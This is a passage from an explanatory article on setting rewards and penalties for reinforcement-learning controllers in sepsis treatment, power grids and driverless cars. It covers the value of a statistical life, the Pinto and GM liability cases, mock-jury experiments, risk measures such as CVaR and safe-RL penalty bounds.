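The last row divides the penalty for a one-point rise in SOFA score by the gap between the rewards for survival and death. It leaves out discounting and a separate, smaller penalty for a SOFA score that stays high. The 2022 function has the larger penalty for death, but under it, avoiding the same deterioration justifies almost five times as much risk of death. Relative to lactate, however, the 2022 function gives survival more weight than the 2017 function does.

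A rise in SOFA is a warning sign as well as a harm, so part of this penalty is shaping reward, and this kind of shaping isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* makes this criticism and warns that the intermediate rewards may affect the treatments the controller learns to recommend.

*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bases rewards on predicted risk instead of fixed terminal rewards. A neural network estimates each patient's probability of dying, *f*, from the current measurements, and the reward for each step is the fall in the log-odds of death, log(*f* / (1 − *f*)). The researchers used log-odds because the probabilities varied over a small range, but using log-odds instead of probabilities can change which treatment looks best.

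Suppose that treatment A always leaves a patient with a 10% risk of death, while treatment B is equally likely to leave a 1% or a 25% risk. The average risk with treatment B is 13%, so it kills three more patients in every 100 than treatment A does.

| | Average risk of death | Expected return, terminal ±15 | Average log-odds of death (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 10% | 12.0 | −2.2 |
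| Treatment B | 13% | 11.1 | −2.8 |

The terminal rewards favour treatment A, while the log-odds reward favours treatment B. Lowering the risk of death from 10% to 1% changes the log-odds much more than raising it from 10% to 25%, although it changes the risk itself by less. The example assumes accurate predictions and no further treatment decisions.

The policies in published studies tend to recommend less treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* reports that one policy trained with the SOFA and lactate rewards recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) tried a terminal reward alone and combined with a step-by-step mortality index. Its fluid policy was closer to no treatment than to what clinicians did, mainly because it avoided large volumes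 of fluid for patients who weren't in shock.

Lower doses could improve on current practice, but they could also reflect a bias in the records. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die, so a controller that doesn't fully account for how sick they were will learn that high doses are dangerous. Raising the penalty for death wouldn't correct that mistake and could reinforce it. One later study guarded against it by keeping the learned policy close to what clinicians already did.

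### What makes a loss estimate usable

Loss estimates are easiest for a designer to use when someone has already recorded the loss in money. A factory can look up what it lost in its last power cut, but households have to guess, and their estimates include things like being unable to work from home. According to ORNL's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*, the main American calculator of outage costs therefore treats the two groups differently, much as the Texas survey does. In aviation, nobody records the losses that result when a pilot stops trusting an alarm.

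The failure also has to happen often enough for people to know what it costs. Larsen (2025) reports that the latest version of the American calculator, released in April 2025, draws on 11 surveys about power cuts of up to 24 hours. Most customers have lived through a short power cut and can judge its cost reasonably well. Scaling up their answers to a week-long blackout would be unreliable, because longer blackouts cause different kinds of losses. ACEP's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)*, a review for Alaska, found in interviews with three businesses that the value per MWh fell as a power cut went on, except where equipment or buildings were damaged.

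Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) estimates these costs for British households only. It starts from the value of lost load and adds harms that arise only in long power cuts, with ten cost factors in all. RMI's *Power Outages Cost More Than We Account For* points out that the value of lost load also misses effects that spread through the economy, such as broken supply chains.

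Because collisions are rare, aircraft designers penalize near collisions, which are more common and which a simulator can count. To put a money value on that penalty, they first need to know how many near collisions would have become real ones. In sepsis, by contrast, deaths are common in the records, but it is hard to tell which of a patient's many doses, if any, caused the death.

Finally, someone has to decide whose losses count. A grid operator pays for the electricity lost in its lines and for changes in production, while its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. The 2022 competition priced undelivered electricity at the market rate, which roughly measures lost sales and leaves out almost all of the customers' losses. The Texas regulator settled the question by asking for a value that covered households and businesses together. Sepsis researchers have no such instruction. The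 patient bears the risk of death, while a hospital, an insurer or the taxpayer pays for the treatment, and the rewards in these studies leave out the cost of treatment.

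## Disputes over pricing deaths and catastrophes

People can agree on whose losses count and still disagree about whether anyone should put a price on a death. American juries have punished carmakers that put such a price in writing. Some people who accept a price for deaths in ordinary crashes doubt that it works for disasters.

### The case for an explicit price

Defenders of pricing point out that every crash penalty already implies a price. Isele's left-turn rewards penalize a collision as much as 218 seconds of delay, which is $1.32 of one traveller's time at $21.80 an hour. The equivalent for LeTS-Drive is about $14, and probably nobody would defend either price.

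Once someone writes a price down, other people can check and use it. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, applied the VSL to General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which the company had linked to 13 deaths. At $9.1 million each, preventing those deaths was worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. The calculation relies on hindsight, as Viscusi admits. It also leaves out injuries and the deaths that came to light later. He found no sign that GM had made such a comparison in the seven or more years it kept the defect from regulators.

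A common price also discourages spending heavily to prevent one kind of death and almost nothing to prevent another. Viscusi borrows an example from Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, who imagined a regulation that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for 40 years, or $250 million per life saved. Breyer compared it to paying an extra $48,077 for a car that cuts the risk of death by 5%. If the government spent the same $100 billion on road improvements that cost $13.7 million per life saved, the most its own test allows, it would save about 7,300 people instead of 400.

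The U.S. Department of Transportation has used the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide on rules for tyre-pressure monitors, stronger car roofs and truck drivers' hours. Viscusi thinks companies should use it too, because they should provide the safety that customers would choose if they fully understood the risks. That standard fits a taxi's passengers better than pedestrians, who aren't its customers.

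### Known victims and imposed risks

Critics doubt that the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on small risks of death, applies to a known victim. A community will spend far more than the VSL to rescue one trapped miner. A car's cameras likewise show a particular person when a pedestrian steps into the road.

Defenders reply that the designer sets the penalty before anyone is in danger, when no one knows who the victims will be. If the penalty rose only when a person came into view, the car would drive fast past parked vans and then become extremely careful in the last second, when it could do less to help. The exact price also hardly matters in that last second. A 50% chance of death is an expected loss of $6.85 million, while hard braking on a clear road costs a few cents, so the car would brake at any plausible price. If the car can miss one person only by endangering another,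 the VSL cancels out and only the two chances of death matter. The price matters most for routine choices of speed and distance, where the risks are small and the VSL is most reliable.

A more serious problem is that people demand much more to accept a new risk than they will pay to remove an old one. Viscusi describes a survey in which shoppers would pay $1.04 more for a bottle of insecticide that cut the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When a new version added a risk of 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the others wanted $2.86 off, almost 14 times as much per unit of risk as shoppers would pay for the reduction.

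People who care most about safety avoid the dangerous jobs that wage studies rely on, but they can't avoid driverless cars in the same way. Some estimates of the VSL for individual groups reach $20 million or more. Viscusi would still use the average unless someone shows that the extra reluctance is more than an overreaction, but he accepts that people who value safety highly are worse off when others impose a risk on them. This is a good reason to use the upper end of the VSL range for people outside the car.

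### Different prices in different countries

The VSL depends on what people can pay, so it rises with income. The European Union railway agency's fallback values for 2016 ranged from €1.7 million per death in Bulgaria to €6.5 million in Luxembourg. Few people would want a car's penalty for killing someone to shrink when it crosses into a poorer country.

A company can avoid this by using one value everywhere, as the American department uses a single average for rich and poor. But in a poorer country, a high value makes trips slower or more expensive than local people would choose, and some of them may travel in a more dangerous vehicle instead.

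Driving would also differ less than the price of a death does, because time is worth less where incomes are lower. Some economists estimate that the VSL rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. If the value of time rises in proportion to income, halving everyone's income lowers the price of a death by about a third and the price of an hour by half. These prices would then justify more delay to prevent a death, but less spending on fuel or better sensors, which cost much the same everywhere.

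### Trading one person's life for other people's time

Suppose that faster driving saves a fleet's passengers $15 million worth of time and kills one more pedestrian. At a VSL of $13.7 million, the reward function counts this as a net gain of $1.3 million, even though the passengers get all of the benefit and the pedestrian's family gets no compensation.

One reply is that most pedestrians also ride in cars, but children and people who can't afford the taxi get less of the benefit. Another is that the society account, unlike the operator's, at least counts the full loss from the pedestrian's death. But the penalty is only a number used in training, so compensation for the family has to come from outside the reward function.

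Some people hold that no amount of convenience for others justifies violating a duty not to kill, so no number of short delays outweighs a death. Even Edward Ivey, an engineer who priced deaths from car fires for General Motors in 1973, wrote that a human fatality is "really beyond value, subjectively".

The usual reply is that all driving puts other people at some risk, so a duty never to risk a life would forbid ambulances as well as taxis. Anyone who allows some risk has to say how much, though they could set a fixed limit on the failure rate instead of a price. The objection is more convincing against choices that most people would call reckless, such as squeezing past a cyclist to save three seconds. A designer can forbid those choices outright and put a price on the risks of the others.

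### The negligence rule

American courts already use a rule that resembles a break-even calculation. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand wrote it as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose a carmaker could prevent ten deaths by spending $400 on each of 100,000 vehicles. The burden is $400 per vehicle and the probability of a preventable death is one in 10,000 per vehicle, so whether the spending is justified depends on the value assigned to a death.

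| Value of a death | Expected loss per vehicle | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000, a typical court award | $80 | No |
| $3 million, the road safety regulator's value around 2000 | $300 | No |
| $9.1 million, the VSL for 2012 | $910 | Yes |
| $13.7 million, the VSL for 2024 | $1,370 | Yes |

Court awards for deaths are low because they mainly replace the family's lost income. Viscusi puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about ten times a worker's lost earnings. A company that values deaths at what it expects to pay in court will therefore reject many precautions that the people at risk would want.

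Courts judge many design cases under product liability instead of negligence, but they often weigh similar factors. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites a California Supreme Court ruling that encouraged manufacturers to balance a design's risks against its benefits. The court issued it two weeks before the best-known case about such balancing went to a jury.

### What the Ford Pinto memo did

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at about 28 to 37 mph. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

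The Pinto case is famous for a memo in which Ford compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. Ford valued a burn death at $200,000. It put the benefits of changing the fuel tank at $49.6 million and the cost at $137.5 million, or $11 a vehicle. In the popular version, which EBSCO repeats in a reference article, a 1973 report showed that paying for lawsuits would be cheaper than fixing the car.

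A 1973 report can't have influenced the design of Grimshaw's car, which Ford built in October 1971. The $137.5 million would pay for $11 changes to 12.5 million vehicles, while the later Pinto recall covered about 1.4 million. Viscusi notes that the memo was about fires after rollovers, not rear impacts, and that Ford wrote it in anticipation of a federal safety rule.

Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), from a blog critical of such lawsuits, summarises research by the law professor Gary Schwartz. According to this summary, the memo covered American cars in general, did not cover lawsuits, and used the regulators' value of life. Viscusi instead traces that value, $200,000, to court awards.

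Viscusi also writes that lawyers used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But Tamura (1981), in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the appeal court's opinion, relied on other evidence in describing what Ford's managers knew:

- Crash tests at 21 mph had punctured the Pinto's fuel tank.
- Changes costing a total of $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear impact at 34 to 38 mph.
- In April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying such changes.
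- Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money.

Tamura found evidence that Ford had been "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". The appeal court had to read the evidence in the winning side's favour, so its account isn't neutral. But it suggests that the popular story, though wrong about the document, is roughly right that Ford weighed people's safety against profit.

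According to Schwartz's figures, reproduced in *Polishing up the Pinto*, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, close to the 7.3 for small cars in general. Its rate of deaths in rear-impact fires was about 22% higher than that of other small cars, though differences in design and a later recall make this comparison unreliable.

Ivey's memo for General Motors did contain a badly wrong price. Ivey also valued each death at $200,000, and he concluded that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth $2.20 per new car. In 1999, six people who had been burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 a car. The jury awarded them $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the court later cut to around $1 billion.

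Viscusi points out that the VSL was then about $7 million, 35 times Ivey's figure, but this compares dollars from 2000 with dollars from 1973. After adjusting for inflation, the VSL was about nine times Ivey's figure, which raises the $2.20 to about $20. Moving the tank would still have been worthwhile. A correct price might not have satisfied the jury, though, since one juror complained that "we're just like numbers, I feel, to them".

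### How mock jurors treated companies that priced lives

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether a better price would help by giving 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car's electrical system. The company could have prevented ten deaths for $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, but had not. In every version, courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* reports a second experiment, with 206 people, that included the last two versions below.

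| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a death | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a death, the regulator's value | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with evidence that similar ones had led to safer designs | 76% | $1 million |

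The change cost $4 million per life saved, so a company that valued each life at the regulator's figure of $3 million was right to reject it by the government's test. The mock jurors punished that company most. Viscusi suggests that they took the company's value for a life as a starting point and felt that the penalty had to exceed it.

The experiments give better evidence about the size of awards than about how often juries make them. In an early abstract, Viscusi wrote that analyses made punitive damages more frequent, but in the published abstract he claimed only that sound analyses didn't make them less frequent. Participants also answered alone after reading a short description. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book on this research, Feigenson lists among the findings that awards become larger and more variable when jurors deliberate.

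MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the result was unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. If so, the jurors may have been reacting partly to a story they already knew. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputed related research by Viscusi and a colleague, who argued that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages. Courts reduce many large awards, as the judges did for Ford and GM, so companies often pay less than the jury awarded.

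### Writing a price into a reward function

A reward function that assigns a value to death is the kind of written record that lawyers used against GM. The function also applies that value many times a minute. Suppose slowing down for three seconds would remove a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a pedestrian. At the 2024 prices, the delay costs 1.8 cents and the risk costs 1.4 cents, so the car does not slow down. If the pedestrian dies, a lawyer can tell the jury that the company could have saved a life for two cents. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed in a case about an escalator that an injured plaintiff comes to court as "a person, not a probability".

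Leaving the price out would not protect the developer much. In the experiment, 85% of mock jurors wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. An expert witness could also calculate the implied price from the other rewards and might get something like $1.32 a collision. In Ford's case, the crash tests and the cheap remedies were damaging even without a price for a life. A developer that releases a controller after it fails a safety test would face the same problem.

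Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, suggest including the cost of legal liability in a driving reward. They warn that this is only a soft constraint, since the car can still choose an unsafe action if the other terms outweigh it. A liability cost based on ordinary compensation would also repeat the carmakers' mistake of pricing deaths at court awards. Viscusi would instead have courts set the total award at the VSL divided by the probability that the company gets caught. A company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would pay ten times the VSL. Courts had not adopted this rule when he wrote.

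He also proposed a legal *safe harbour* for companies that follow the government's procedures and use its VSL. Plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis as evidence if a safety feature failed the test, but they could if it passed and the company left it out anyway. Without such a law, a developer's best defence is probably to use the official VSL and keep a record of the safety improvements it led to, as in the version of the experiment with the fewest punitive awards. Using the official VSL may still lead to a larger award than a lower value would have, but a lower value would make the car more dangerous.

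### Losses with few precedents

Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that mock jurors made their worst errors in cases with a low probability and a large loss. Expected loss is consistent in such cases, but it ignores how the loss is spread. Over a million trips, a thousand crashes that cost $10,000 each and one crash that costs $10 million both average $10 a trip, so a controller that maximises expected return treats them as equal.

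For repair bills, that is reasonable, since a large insurer can pay either, but a small company might go bankrupt after the single large loss. People may also think that a disaster does more harm than the same losses spread over many years. *Risk aversion* means preferring a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

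The average loss may also be hard to estimate when losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large losses are rare but still make up much of the total. For example, a loss ten times as large might be only about ten times as rare.

| Loss per crash | Share of crashes | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | $9,000 |
| $100,000 | 9% | $9,000 |
| $1 million | 0.9% | $9,000 |
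| $10 million | 0.09% | $9,000 |
| $100 million | 0.01% | $10,000 |

The expected loss is $46,000 a crash, although nine crashes in ten cost only $10,000. If a company has records of 1,000 crashes, there is a 90% chance that none cost $100 million and a 37% chance that none cost more than $1 million. With no loss above $1 million in its records, the company would estimate the average at about $27,000. A single $100 million crash would add $100,000 to that average.

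More data on ordinary crashes wouldn't show how large a loss the table should include. If a tenth of the $100 million crashes cost $1 billion instead, the expected loss would rise to $55,000. The penalty then depends on a judgement about events that nobody has recorded, so the designer should test the controller under several assumptions about them.

### A fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a fleet of driverless cars may run the same software. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone in a year. If the failures are independent, the fleet kills one person a year on average, and the chance of ten or more deaths is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a faulty update makes every car kill someone. The average is still one death a year, but it comes from a small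 chance of 10,000 deaths.

Training on individual trips can't distinguish these two fleets. Each car has the same chance of killing someone in both, so the expected return of a trip is the same. Raising the crash penalty makes the controller more cautious about the failures in its simulator, but the cars can still fail together.

The operator's losses also stop growing once the company runs out of money. At $13.7 million each, 10,000 deaths are a loss of $137 billion, but a company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion. Viscusi notes that GM's 2009 bankruptcy may have protected it from some of the claims over its ignition switches.

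### Extra weight for disasters

One remedy is to make the penalty rise faster than the number of deaths. With *N* deaths in a crash, the penalty could be

penalty = VSL × N^1.2

One death then costs $13.7 million, as before, while 100 deaths in one crash cost $3.4 billion instead of $1.37 billion. The exponent of 1.2 is only an example. A larger one would express greater aversion to disasters.

With the extra weight, a controller using this formula would accept up to 251 separate deaths to avoid one crash that kills 100 people. Someone who dies alone loses as much as someone who dies with 99 others, so a designer needs a reason to treat the crash as worse than 100 separate deaths. That reason could be damage to public trust or to a whole town. If that damage can be estimated, adding it as a separate loss is clearer than including it in an exponent.

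### Gross disproportion

British law gives safety extra weight in another way. The rules that the Health and Safety Executive enforces require employers to take every reasonably practicable precaution. Under a test that dates from a 1949 coal mine case, an employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The American formula instead makes a precaution optional once its cost exceeds the expected loss.

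The law doesn't set a fixed multiple. Evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggested a multiple of about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. Britain valued a prevented road death at about £1.7 million in 2013. At that value, a precaution that prevents one death is required unless it costs more than £3.4 million with a multiple of 2, or £17 million with a multiple of 10.

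A designer can apply the same idea by multiplying the penalty for a death, which is a simple way to allow for errors in the VSL and for people who never agreed to the risk. With a factor of 10, the $5 taxi trip from the earlier example breaks even at 270 million km per death instead of 27 million. The higher figure is about twice the distance American drivers travel per death.

The factor also makes the car slower. At human drivers' death rate, removing all risk of death would justify adding 29 minutes to a 15-minute trip, compared with about three minutes without the factor. If passengers respond by driving themselves, the extra caution could lead to more deaths. The factor is the same for every death unless the designer raises it for larger accidents, as the Sizewell evidence suggested for higher risks.

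### Averaging the worst outcomes

Instead of changing the penalty, a designer can change what training optimises. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If *L* is the loss and α is the share of outcomes to leave out, then

CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

*E* is the expected value. The best *c* is the loss at which the worst outcomes begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed *c*. Training can adjust *c* along with the policy. With α = 0, CVaR is the expected loss.

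The table applies this to a million trips that contain either 1,000 crashes of $10,000 or one crash of $10 million, with no other losses.

| Trips included in the average | 1,000 crashes of $10,000 | One crash of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | $10 | $10 |
| Worst 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |

In the last row, the worst ten trips in the million include the $10 million crash and nine trips without a loss, so the average is $1 million. Averaging the worst 1% of trips gives the same result in both cases, because all the crashes fall within that 1%. A designer who wants CVaR to discourage disasters has to choose a share smaller than the rate of ordinary crashes, which makes CVaR hard to estimate. If the large crash happens once in a million trips on average, a simulation of a million trips has a 37% chance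 of containing none.

Minimising CVaR can also increase the total loss. If CVaR covers only the worst 1 in 100,000 trips, 2,000 crashes of $10,000 can score better than one crash of $10 million, even though they cost twice as much in total. It also leaves out the other 99,999 trips, so the car could waste passengers' time on ordinary journeys without lowering its score. Combining CVaR with the expected loss prevents this, but the designer then has to choose how much weight to give each.

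What counts as one outcome matters as much as the share. For a single car, CVaR is the same whether failures are independent or come from a shared update. For the fleet of 10,000 cars, with each year counted as one outcome, the worst one year in 1,000 averages about six deaths if failures are independent and 1,000 if they come from a shared fault. A designer can reduce the second figure without changing the reward function by sending each update to 100 cars first. If the fault appears immediately, it kills at most 100 people instead of 10,000.

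## Penalties and limits derived from a safety requirement

Basing a penalty on economic losses requires an estimate of what a failure would cost, and for disasters that estimate may be little better than a guess. A designer can start from a safety requirement instead. If the controller must never fail, the designer works out how large the penalty has to be for the best policy to avoid failure, regardless of what the failure would cost. If some failures are tolerable, the designer sets a maximum failure rate, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps failures within that limit.

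### How large a penalty rules out failure

A car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian hasn't hit anyone yet, but it can no longer avoid the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state *irrecoverable*. An action is unsafe if it causes a failure or makes one unavoidable. They assume that the failure then follows within *H* steps, and that the controller receives a penalty of *C* at every step after the failure, forever.

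Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards the controller can get for an ordinary step. The best that can follow an unsafe action is *H* steps at r_max and then the penalty. With a discount factor of γ, this is worth

[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] / (1 − γ)

The worst that can follow a safe action is r_min at every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The unsafe action is always the worse choice if the first amount is smaller than the second, which means that

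C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If failure follows within 10 steps, *C* only has to exceed about 0.11. The controller can gain at most 9.6 in discounted reward before it fails, and a penalty of 0.11 at every later step cancels that. If failure can take 500 steps, *C* has to exceed about 151.

A penalty of *C* at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) at the moment of failure, where γ is the discount factor. The table gives this single penalty for two values of γ.

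| Most steps between the unsafe action and the failure | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| 40 | 49 | 667 |
| 500 | 15,100 | 7.6 × 10²³ |

Without discounting, the single penalty for 500 steps would only have to exceed 500, the most the controller could earn before failing. A discount factor of 0.99 makes the required penalty 30 times as large, because it shrinks the distant penalty more than the nearer rewards. CIRL, with a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps a second, would be in the right-hand column. If a car needs four seconds, or 40 steps, to stop, the penalty has to be 667 times the largest reward for a step. Reducing the discounting is therefore often better than raising the penalty.

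Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm around the formula. It learns to predict the effects of the controller's actions, trains the controller on predicted runs of ten steps, and recalculates *C* from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, hitting its head on the ground. They removed the bonus that some of these tasks normally give for staying upright, so that the ordinary reward wouldn't already contain the safety requirement. The robots earned about as much reward as those trained with several other safety methods and had far fewer failures.

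The robots still failed sometimes, and the proof does not cover the version the team tested. The proof applies to a controller that uses the worst of several predictions, but in the experiments this made the robots too cautious to explore, so the team used the average prediction instead.

### Why a larger penalty does no harm

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result. Under the paper's assumptions, there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure and earns the highest return that any safe policy can earn. Raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal, because these policies never incur it.

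If this result applied to driving, most of the argument over the price of a death would be irrelevant. Suppose a car can always avoid hitting a pedestrian by waiting one minute, and the only cost of waiting is the lost time. At $21.80 an hour, that minute is worth just over 36 cents. Any larger penalty would make the car wait, so penalties of 37 cents and $13.7 million would lead to the same driving.

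The result depends on several assumptions:

- The same action in the same state always has the same result, so chance plays no part.
- The controller starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.
- Once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within some maximum time.

The first of these is the least realistic for a road. Another driver may swerve or a tyre may burst, so the same action can end safely one day and in a crash the next. The second also matters, since no penalty can prevent a crash if the car starts too close to an obstacle. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So et al., 2026) points out that designers don't know in advance which starting conditions have a safe solution. The paper's method searches for these conditions while it trains the policy, and it handled over 50% more of the difficult ones than the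 best existing method.

The third assumption can fail in a mathematical model even when it holds for the real machine. Smooth models often predict that a system can stay near the point of failure for any length of time, while real machines tip over or collide fairly quickly. Massiani and colleagues suggest using a model that changes suddenly at that point.

A designer usually can't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, because it depends on details of the system that nobody knows exactly. In the paper's formula, the penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the length of time the controller looks ahead. A designer who doesn't know the exact threshold can choose a penalty well above it, although in practice a very large penalty can make training unstable.

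If a designer can rule out failure completely, a penalty may not be necessary. A *safety filter* is a separate program that replaces any unsafe action before the controller carries it out, as the truck controller's rule against dangerous lane changes did. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* proves that a filter need not reduce long-run performance if it leaves the controller enough freedom. The designer still has to know which actions are unsafe, which is difficult on a public road.

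### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allowed for chance. They looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the other rewards are, and called it the *Minmax penalty*. They assume that there is no discounting and that every run ends in either a safe state or an unsafe one. The reward for ending in an unsafe state is

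the lower of r_min and −(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

The *diameter* is the largest expected number of steps a run can take to end, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The *controllability* measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. Any two policies are compared in the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and the controllability is the smallest such difference across all pairs of policies. It is 1 when the controller fully determines the outcome, and it approaches 0 as the outcome comes to depend only on chance.

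The example has four states: a start, a middle state, a goal and an unsafe state. From the start, the safer action leads to the middle with probability 1 − *p* and to the unsafe state with probability *p*. The riskier action reverses the two probabilities. From the middle, the controller reaches the goal with probability 1 − *p* at each step and otherwise stays there. Every step has a reward of −1.

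If *p* is 0, the controller needs two steps to reach the goal and one to reach the unsafe state. With a failure penalty of 1, failing is the quickest way to stop losing reward, so the best policy fails every time. The penalty has to exceed 2 to prevent this, and the formula gives exactly 2.

For other values of *p*, going through the middle reduces the total reward by 1 + 1 / (1 − *p*) on average, so the safer action is better once the penalty exceeds that amount. The table compares this threshold, calculated directly from the example, with the formula's value.

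| *p* | Minmax formula | Penalty that is actually needed | Failure rate of the safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 | 25% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 2.96 | 49% |

The formula always gives a large enough penalty here, but that penalty can be far higher than necessary. With *p* at 0.1, for example, a penalty of 2.2 is enough to make the safer action the better one. This contradicts the 2023 theorem, under which any penalty smaller than the formula's would make the best policy unsafe.

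The team has since changed the theorem. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) give lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty instead of an exact value in *ROSARL*, a conference poster with the same title. They also report that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem. The abstract of the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the algorithm and experiments and contains no claim to an exact threshold.

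During training, the algorithm estimates how much reward the controller can expect from each state. The penalty for a failure is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates so far, so if they range from −3 to 1, the penalty is 4. This treats controllability as 1. When chance affects outcomes, accidental failures lower some of the estimates, which gradually raises the penalty.

The researchers first tried the algorithm on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. A random action replaced the controller's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, low ones led to more falls into the lava and high ones slowed training. The learned penalty balanced the two effects reasonably well, and it rose when random actions became more common.

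They then trained a simulated robot to reach goals without hitting obstacles, and compared the algorithm with three established ones, two of which had a limit of zero on failures. Robots trained with the established algorithms still hit obstacles fairly often. The robot trained with the learned penalty hit them much less often but also earned less reward. Massiani and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which penalties also did better than one of these limit-based algorithms. A penalty can therefore work well in practice even where the proofs don't apply.

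The method treats every failure as equally bad. The researchers suggest giving less serious failures a fraction of the full penalty, but choosing the fractions still requires comparing harms, which the value of a statistical life and the injury scale are meant to do.

### When some risk always remains

In the four-state example with *p* at 0.1, the safest policy still fails on one run in ten, and no penalty can change that. More complicated tasks usually have many policies with different combinations of risk and reward, and the penalty determines how much reward the controller gives up to reduce the risk.

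As with aircraft alerts, a safer policy is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds the policy's extra cost divided by the reduction in the probability of failure. Suppose slowing down costs a passenger $1 worth of time and removes a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, about 73 times the VSL. If another $1 of delay removes a one-in-a-trillion chance, the penalty for that step would have to exceed $1 trillion. A designer who insists on the lowest possible risk must keep raising the penalty as long as driving more slowly removes a little more risk, and if staying parked carries no risk, the car eventually stays parked.

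In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues prioritise safety during training without using a penalty. Their method first minimises the probability of failure, then maximises return among the safest policies. This works well if many policies are equally safe, as when a robot can reach its goal by several routes that all avoid the hazard. On a road, two policies almost never have exactly the same risk, so the first step usually leaves only one policy, and a car would add an hour to a trip to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a crash.

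The 2024 *ROSARL* poster openly puts safety before the task, saying that the robots still complete their tasks when doing so doesn't compromise safety. Giving up the task may be right for a robot next to a molten furnace, but a taxi that never leaves the depot is useless. In sepsis treatment, the purpose of the task is the patient's survival, so a controller that minimises deaths doesn't sacrifice the task, though it may ignore the cost and side effects of treatment.

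### Putting a limit on failures

*Constrained learning* accepts some risk and puts a limit on it. The designer chooses *d*, the highest acceptable number of failures per trip, and the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise expected return, subject to expected failures ≤ d

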